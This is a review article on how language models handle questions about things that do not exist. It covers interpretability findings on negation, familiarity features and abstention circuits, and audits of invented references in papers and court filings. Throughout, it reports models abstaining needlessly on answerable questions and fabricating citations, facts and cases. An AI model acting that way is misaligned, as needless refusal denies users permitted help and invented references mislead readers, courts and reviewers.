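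The model therefore builds a concept of what is left and suppresses what the "not" rules out. Zhou and colleagues conclude that building the new concept matters more than suppressing the old one. A language model used as a judge identified words related to the negated concept among the ten most favoured words in more than 80% of examples, and words for the original concept among the most suppressed in more than 30%. Part of this gap may arise because almost any place name outside Asia fits "not in Asia", for example, while far fewer words mean Asia.

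The causal tests are consistent with this account. To disable attention in a layer, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and the first token, so it couldn't collect information from the rest of the prompt. Disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy. For the last column of the table, they disabled attention in every layer from a chosen point onwards. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, and the models kept nearly all their accuracy on affirmative prompts.

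These gains are slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues report results for the best starting layer in each model. Even then, the models answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so interference from late attention is only part of the problem. A component's role can also change with the text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced that older model's response to negation to a small set of attention heads. Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences but more sensitive on another test set.

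Yoon and colleagues found that open-weight models were more likely to repeat "Madrid" when they had been more confident in it. This would fit a competition between "not" and a learned association, because a stronger association would need a stronger correction. But Zhou and colleagues studied base models completing a sentence, while the commercial models that repeated such answers had been through post-training, which may change the relative strength of the two.

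### Features for familiar names

Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, has features that respond to whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they then found features that were active almost exclusively on one group or the other. One responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

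These features affect what the model does. In the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's pattern from the model's weights made it decline far less often. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Across all the questions, however, this feature reduced refusals only slightly. The added patterns were about twice as large as the model's own activations. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

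Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which was not trained to decline questions, but the same features control refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. In the base model, the unknown-name feature reduces later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with retrieving facts about it.

The known and unknown names all came from Wikidata, so the unknown names belonged to real things that the model could recall nothing about. The feature also responds to invented names such as "Turquoise Submarine", but this does not show that it distinguishes invented songs from obscure ones. Jung and Gonen's results for invented and rare names suggest the same limit.

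### "Can't answer" as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, traced how the features affected one another, and checked the results by changing those features in the real model.

Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without a chat format, Claude continued with "Pickleball". Claude appears not to have learned who Michael Batkin is during training, and a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Claude replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

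In the chat format, a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then replies "Basketball". Michael Batkin's name activates nothing that would suppress the group, so the model declines to answer.

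Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, so the features probably account for only part of the mechanism.

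This work supports Ferrando and colleagues' main finding, using a different model and method. But the evidence that declining is the default comes from detailed studies of a few prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### A familiar name with unfamiliar papers

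The same mechanism could lead a model to produce a false citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Karpathy's name activated several of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression Claude declined. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written. A similar process might produce references that credit nonexistent articles to real researchers, but in this case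 the article exists and only the attribution is wrong.

Errors about familiar names may be especially hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is using a real association between Obama and that city, while one that gives Portland for the obscure Brenda Johnston has probably just picked a plausible city. To distinguish the two, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

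They then tried out existing methods for detecting fabrication on each kind of error. The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Llama 3 8B | Detecting the error (AUROC) | Declining after training to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Error with a strong association, such as Obama and Chicago | 0.48–0.69 | 33% |
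| Error without one, such as Johnston and Portland | 0.86–0.93 | 82% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers results from their sorting method, which defines associated errors by their reliance on the name. But the two groups also resembled each other in ways the sorting didn't guarantee, such as the strength of the activations for the name itself.

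For the most popular subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so associated errors made up almost 30% of the mistakes. For the least popular subjects, about 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors. A familiarity signal would be most useful for obscure names and least useful for famous ones, which people probably ask about more often.

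### One signal or several?

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for an internal signal of unanswerable questions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They averaged the activations from questions that a passage couldn't answer and subtracted the average for questions that it could. The result is a direction, a pattern that can be measured in new activations or added to them. Adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer without enough information. If unfamiliar names produced the same signal as incomplete passages, a single repair might improve abstention on both.

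The direction also worked fairly well on datasets other than the one used to find it. When Lavi and colleagues tested it on three others, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained probe. It also worked on some questions about matters of opinion. However, nearly all of these tests involved passages or the meaning of a question rather than recognition of a name.

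Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, included names in a similar test of Gemma 2. A probe trained on incomplete passages was right about 90% of the time on new questions of that kind and also did well on equations with an undefined variable. It did badly at detecting whether the model knew the age of the actor Gerard Butler or of an unfamiliar "Tania Scott". A few of the best features from the sparse autoencoder did better on these names but failed on another set of questions about passages. In one layer, the features that worked well for celebrities were different from the ones that worked for incomplete passages.

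In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) more directly compared three reasons to abstain. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in only one phrase. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without "2006", because there is more than one film of that name. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes unanswerable when a fictional title replaces the real one. Other pairs turn a harmful request into a harmless one. For each kind of pair, they calculated a direction as Lavi and colleagues did.

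In Qwen3-4B, these directions overlapped only slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity at the most effective layers was 0.16 between ambiguous questions and fictional names, 0.19 between fictional names and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The similarity between random directions in activations of this size typically differs from 0 by about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but most of each direction is specific to one reason for abstaining.

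Even this small overlap had effects. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film "When We First Met", Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character, and gave an uncertain answer. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, the model answered that Emily Lacey played her. Neither the character nor the actress exists. Changing the direction for ambiguity affected questions about fictional names but not harmful requests, while changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of prompt. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and used a language model to write the pairs.

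Together, these studies suggest that failing to recognise a name and noticing a gap in a passage are partly separate processes that can lead to the same reply. None of them involved comparing an original with a shortened copy, so they don't test the hypothesis that omitted lines leave the attention mechanism with nothing to match.

### The commit-abstain circuit

For a model to abstain, an internal signal in favour of abstaining still has to outweigh whatever favours an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both influences in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, the general questions of KUQ (some of which have no definite answer), and MuSiQue (where some questions lack one of the documents needed to answer them).

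Just before a model produces its first token, every token in its vocabulary has a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unanswerable", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculated

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

If "The" scores 12 and the best abstaining token scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model should answer. If the abstaining token scores 14, the margin is −2 and the model should abstain. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained.

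The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, a share that ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In these cases the models tended to give an unsupported answer. They also abstained needlessly on about 32% of the answerable questions in the test, so a tendency to answer too often does not fully explain their errors.

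A model's final scores are a sum of contributions from its attention heads and from the other blocks in each layer. The margin can therefore be split up in the same way:

margin = constant + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each v is the contribution of one component, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each one a dial that could turn its output down. They adjusted all the dials together to make the margin high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones. Next they added pressure to turn every dial up, and in a separate run to turn every dial down, and kept the components whose dials did not move with the pressure. These components make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components.

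The components that Nguyen and colleagues class as promoting an answer are generally in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. The running total of contributions across layers favoured answering for the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained correctly. In those cases, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When the model gave an unsupported answer, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too late or too little.

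This calculation could make the signal to abstain appear to arise later in the model than it does. It measures only each component's direct effect on the final scores, so if an early component detects a missing fact and passes the information on, the calculation attributes the effect to a later component.

Removing components from the circuit also gave results that early commitment and late correction do not fully explain. Models answered more often without the abstention-promoting components, as expected, but they also answered more often without the components that supposedly promote answering. In the second case, abstentions turned into answers at a rate of 31.7%, while answers turned into abstentions at a rate of 3.4%. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the early components both push towards an answer and carry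 much of the information about whether a question has one.

Strengthening the components had more predictable results, but it mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting group up to threefold, unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% and needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answer-promoting group had the reverse effect. At extreme strengths, the answer-promoting group almost eliminated needless abstentions, but the abstention-promoting group did not eliminate unsupported answers even at a thousand times its normal strength.

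To make better use of the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide from its contributions whether a model should answer. This table compares its average accuracy with that of other methods:

| What decides whether to answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 69% |
| A network trained on the same number of random components outside the circuit | 69% |
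| HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full activations | 79% |
| A network trained on the circuit | 81% |

The circuit contains more useful information than randomly chosen components. But HaMI scores within about two points of the circuit network without using the circuit, so most of the gain doesn't require finding it. The circuit network also outperformed the margin on two datasets it wasn't trained on, by 6.9 points on average, and in two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

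Most of the improvement came from a drop in needless abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7%. Unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%, if the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the earlier error rates imply. If the network were only strengthening a weak signal to abstain, unsupported answers should have fallen more.

### Whether a model could use the signal

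Nguyen and colleagues describe an unsupported answer as a failure of control rather than knowledge: the model has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* draws a similar conclusion about unsolvable maths problems. The evidence for this view is strongest for negation, because disabling late attention produced some right answers without adding any new knowledge to the model.

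The evidence is weaker for abstention. The network that reads the circuit learned from questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, so it had information that the model lacked. Activations can differ between the two kinds of question without giving the model a judgement it could act on. Similarly, if a student's handwriting gets slightly worse whenever a question is too hard, a teacher with enough marked papers could learn to predict the student's mistakes from the handwriting, but the student might not know which answers were wrong.

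In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of models that went on to answer wrongly. They used the logit lens, a corrected version of it, and a trained probe, because how many right answers seem to be present depends on the method. All three methods detected the right token in a substantial share of the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson then raised the support for that token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. In most of the models, this made it the top choice in the majority of failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, because the model also had to produce the rest of the name. A right answer can therefore be detectable inside a model that can't produce it, even when its first token is given more support. The results also depend on careful measurement. An earlier version of the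 study applied one step of the calculation twice, and its reconstruction matched the model's own top choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction.

For questions about things that don't exist, the signal researchers have found reflects familiarity. That would be enough to make a model decline a question about Michael Batkin, but not to justify saying that no such person exists. The signal might also fail on PhantomBench names such as "levamisole dermatitis", because their real parts could activate features for known things, but nobody appears to have checked this.

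Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the models in these studies are open-weight, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, margins generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger models of a family. The strongest models of 2026 may have clearer signals or use them better, but GPT-6 Astra's needless abstentions on satellite images suggest its decisions about when to answer are still unreliable.

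## Field studies of citations to works that do not exist

Someone checking a published paper has only its reference list and must use searches to work out which cited works are real. Researchers tried this in four recent audits, and the two largest produced estimates of how common invented references are that differ about twentyfold.

### From 111 million references to an estimate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, dating from 2020 to August 2025. The papers come from three archives of preprints, which authors post before peer review or without it, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. arXiv holds mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds biology, and SSRN holds social science and law. The researchers searched for each reference in four steps:

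1. Software extracts the title and looks for it in an index built from two large catalogues of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This leaves 4.9% of references unmatched.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reads the unmatched references and removes those that probably cite something other than academic work. The unmatched share falls to 2.33%.
3. The software had garbled some titles, so the researchers extract them again and repeat the search, which leaves 1.54%.
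4. They look up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference counts as real if there is a clearly matching record, or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

The last rule is lenient, because an invented title that several authors have copied would count as real.

Some references failed all four steps even before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers inspected examples, they found formatting faults and works that the main catalogues don't cover, so they don't assume that an unmatched reference is invented. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat it as the normal level of error and count only the excess as invented. If 10 references in 1,000 had failed to match before and 14 failed now, they would estimate that 4 in 1,000 were invented, without identifying which ones.

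This method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. The estimate would be too high if authors began citing more works that the catalogues lack, and too low if AI tools helped them format real references more cleanly. Besides the timing, differences between arXiv's subfields also suggest a link with language models. The rate of invented references rises with the estimated use of AI in writing abstracts. The correlation is 0.441, so AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

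These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data:

| Archive | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, which has a low rate of invented references but is very large. The researchers examined only a 10% sample of its recent papers, so much of the 2025 estimate is extrapolated from that sample as well as projected to the end of the year.

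### One or two inventions among many real references

The invented references behind these totals were mostly spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. On SSRN, the share of heavily affected papers rose more, by 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers rose by 7.4 points.

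A reviewer who spot-checks a few references in such a paper will probably pick real ones. arXiv's moderators don't check reference lists, but they reject many affected papers for other reasons. In August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past moderation. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journals in the lowest tenth for scientific impact had more invented references and those in the highest tenth had fewer, with no consistent trend in between.

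Authors named in invented references are 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile than those named in real ones. When they do match, they tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Andrej Karpathy's name was enough to switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. But famous names are also common in training text, which could explain the pattern without any such mechanism.

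### Why 0.27% and one in 277 are not comparable

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.47 million PubMed Central articles, as reported in The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

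The Lancet figure of one in 277 (0.36%) is a share of papers, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.27% of references that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives for PubMed Central. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which allows a rough conversion. The Lancet team checked 97.1 million references, or about 39 per paper, so 10,000 papers would contain about 390,000 references, and 51.3 is 0.013% of that. By this measure, invented references are about twenty times rarer than in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

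Without such a conversion, a rate per paper is hard to interpret, because it depends on the length of reference lists. If each reference has an independent chance q of being invented, a paper with n references has at least one invention with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each reference has an independent 0.2% chance of being invented, the chance that a paper contains at least one invented reference is about 2% with 10 references and 18% with 100. The share of papers affected also depends on how invented references cluster, since eight among 100 papers could affect eight papers or only one. In the Lancet audit, the average affected paper had about 1.1 invented references in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026, so the number of invented references grew faster than the number of affected papers.

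The twentyfold gap probably reflects differences in method more than differences in the papers checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. The Lancet team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which left out about 28 million others. They looked up each identifier and searched for the title if the record didn't match. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit included a reference to one only if the reference carried an invented identifier or another article's. The audit may therefore have excluded many of the references it was meant to find. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated the precision of its method but not its recall, so nobody knows how many invented references it missed.

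The Lancet figure is therefore probably too low. The other figure could be too high if ordinary matching errors have increased since 2022, or too low if many invented citations use real titles. Both audits find a steep rise beginning in mid-2024.

### Audits with checks by hand

Two smaller audits used software only to find suspicious references, which people then checked. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025). The software flagged 2,950 papers with references that mention one of these conferences or arXiv but have no close match in four databases. People confirmed an invented reference in 295 of these papers, only 20 of them from 2024. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one invented reference.

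This is about ten times the Lancet rate for early 2026, but it doesn't show that language researchers are ten times as careless as medical ones. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as invented when it resembled a real paper but got at least two details wrong, such as the authors and page numbers. They stopped checking a paper after confirming one invented reference, so a rate per reference can't be calculated from their results.

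In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) screened 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. They selected 464 candidates and confirmed that 30 were invented. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in the study, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, and 2.3% of the 2026 papers had at least one. A paper at another venue cited a nonexistent study of novice programmers by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", a garbled form of the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a real researcher who co-authored the audit.

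Of the 30 references, 13 appeared to be entirely made up, and the other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* checks only titles, so it would have accepted most of these 17 as real. If fabricated references in other fields are similar, its estimate leaves out many of them.

### When a missing record means a missing work

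An auditor who finds no record of a paper cannot tell from that alone whether the paper was invented or the catalogues do not cover it. A model with no information about the paper faces the same problem.

Sakai and colleagues' results show how weak a single failed match can be:

| Suspicious references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14.4% |
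| 3 | 91 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 60.7% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 85.7% |

Some of this increase is expected, since a paper with four suspicious references has four chances of containing an invented one. But if each reference had an independent 5.5% chance of being invented, only about 20% of those papers would contain one, a third of the actual share. Sakai and colleagues explain that scanning errors and database gaps seldom affect the same paper several times. Ignoring papers with only one or two suspicious references would therefore avoid most false alarms, but it would miss two-thirds of the papers with invented references.

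Catalogues also contain false records. Google Scholar listed a 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Sakai and colleagues could not find in the proceedings or anywhere else, and other papers cite it. Semantic Scholar had cut off the end of a real paper's title, so a reference copied from that record failed to match. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds that titles known to Google Scholar only from other papers' reference lists have become much more common since 2024. As these entries accumulate, a successful search also becomes weaker evidence that a work exists.

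Studies of chatbots differ in how they classify cited works that reviewers can't find. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* counts every article that its reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* keeps "non-retrievable" as a separate category, because a work may exist in a source that the search doesn't cover. The first rule risks over-closure, which means concluding that a work doesn't exist when the sources searched are too incomplete to show that.

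A better way to establish that a work doesn't exist is to check a source that would have to contain it. Denny and colleagues rejected a reference to pages 974–980 of the 2023 SIGCSE proceedings partly because no paper starts on page 974. The last step in *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, after searches of Google Scholar, PubMed and other services have failed, is to open the journal at the stated volume and pages. Finding a different article there shows that the reference is wrong, but it could still be a real article with mistyped details, which is why the title searches come first.

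### What reference-checking tools get wrong

Several free tools now automate the searches. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious faults, such as the wrong authors or a DOI that leads nowhere.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
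|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the correct references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. Badalova and Mayr attribute these errors to mistakes in reading references from PDF files, unusual formatting, gaps in the databases and limits on how the tools can query them.

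The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where invented references are much rarer than in this test, in which almost a third of the references had problems. If 4 references in 1,000 were invented, close to the estimate for arXiv, and the error rates stayed the same, RefChecker would flag about 4 invented references and 505 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. This calculation is pessimistic. The test is small, one document supplied 26 of the 33 problems, and cleaner reference lists might cause fewer false alarms. HalRef's score may also be unfair, because its developer designed the tool for papers in the ACL conference format.

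Better matching software would not remove all of these errors, because the records themselves can be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct but the publisher's electronic copy of it was faulty. One copy had split the surname "Chesñevar" in two at the "ñ".

### What an invented reference doesn't reveal

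A reference in a published paper is what remains after a person has used a model, or some other source, and decided what to keep. Roughly,

share of references invented = share taken from a model × share the model invents × share nobody removes

Different combinations of model use and model accuracy can produce the same rate of nonexistent citations in published papers. Suppose authors take 3% of their references from a model that invents a fifth of them, and they remove half of the invented ones before publication. The published rate is 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3%. If they take 30% of their references from a better model that invents only 2%, and again remove half of the invented ones, the rate is also 0.3%. The published rate could therefore rise while models improve, because more people use them.

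None of the four audits records which model an author used, and models can differ widely in how often they fabricate citations. In the small hypospadias study, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations, but 34 of its 40 were general mentions of guidelines with nothing specific to check.

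The audits also don't show whether the model could search the web. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* notes that the steepest rise in invented citations began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggests that newer tools that search for and collect citations automatically may be responsible. If so, access to search did not prevent invented citations and may have led people to check less. But the timing would also fit a gradual increase in how many authors asked chatbots for references.

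Some of the references may not come directly from a model. Authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar, and the Lancet team lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) among the possible causes.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have also cited court judgments that do not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls fake citations AI's best-known mistake in legal work and notes that most of the decisions recorded since then involve people without a lawyer.

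Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used database of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, and stood at 117 a little more than halfway through the fourth quarter. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and Charlotin may still find more from earlier months. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't regard the total as large.

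Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, including some where the use of AI was merely alleged. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them. Coverage is best in the United States, where court documents are easiest to obtain. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate register, which reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

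One of the latest British cases involves the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to the service's decision to continue prosecuting a child. In her written record of that decision, a senior prosecutor referred three times to a 2024 judgment, *R v J*, which doesn't exist. She later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge because the relevant question was whether the legal principles in the record were correct, and they found no error in them.

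The judgment doesn't establish where *R v J* came from. The Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), relays a report in *The Guardian* that the case appeared in an AI-generated answer to a web search. If that is right, the prosecutor may have received an invented case without opening a chatbot.

### Rules and penalties

Courts can already punish people who mislead them, and judges have used those powers against people who cite invented cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that penalties for misusing AI range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to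 the police.

Academic rules are newer. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some computing education venues now reject such papers without review. The Association for Computing Machinery may retract a paper if an author's use of AI has compromised its content. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

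Publishers have been slower to correct papers already in print. At the time of the Lancet audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Sakai and colleagues favour corrections and checks before submission over automatic penalties, because an author may have copied a false entry from a database in good faith.

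## Missing search results, data fields and tools

When a language model works with search results, documents, software libraries or tools, the item it needs may be missing. The model then has to judge what the absence proves, as a citation auditor does after an empty search. Some tasks give it no obvious way to report that the item is missing.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. A passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer. In an example from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), the question is which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage names CERN. Another explains that the error means a server can't find a page, perhaps because someone mistyped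 the address, but doesn't name the laboratory.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, and 52 had insufficient passages. Five models responded to those 52 as follows:

| Model | Right answer | Abstained | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
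| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

Each question is worth almost two percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. All five models date from 2024. The models may have reached the right answers by filling gaps in the passages with what they learned in training, rather than by guessing. In larger tests on three standard sets of questions, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages didn't contain enough information. A system that abstained from all such questions would lose those correct answers.

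Adding passages also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, though much of that drop may be justified, since many of the passages contained the answer. Gemma's results are more worrying, because it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly when the passages were insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient passages, which may be harder, but difficulty alone can't explain the increase. Those questions made up at least 22.6% of each test set, so even if they accounted for all of Gemma's wrong answers without passages, its error rate on them would have been at most about 45%. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that having any related text makes a model more confident.

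### Searches that find nothing

If a search returns no related text, a model may be more likely to answer that something doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen noticed that the chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude now often search the web before answering, and that in many cases this helps them abstain when asked about invented names. They think the lack of matches is probably the reason. They observed this informally and did not measure it, and they list several limits. A search for a rare term may return a few matches and still lead to a fabrication. In languages other than English, a search may miss real things and make the model abstain needlessly. Some organizations, such as hospitals and security agencies, may not be able to let a model search at all.

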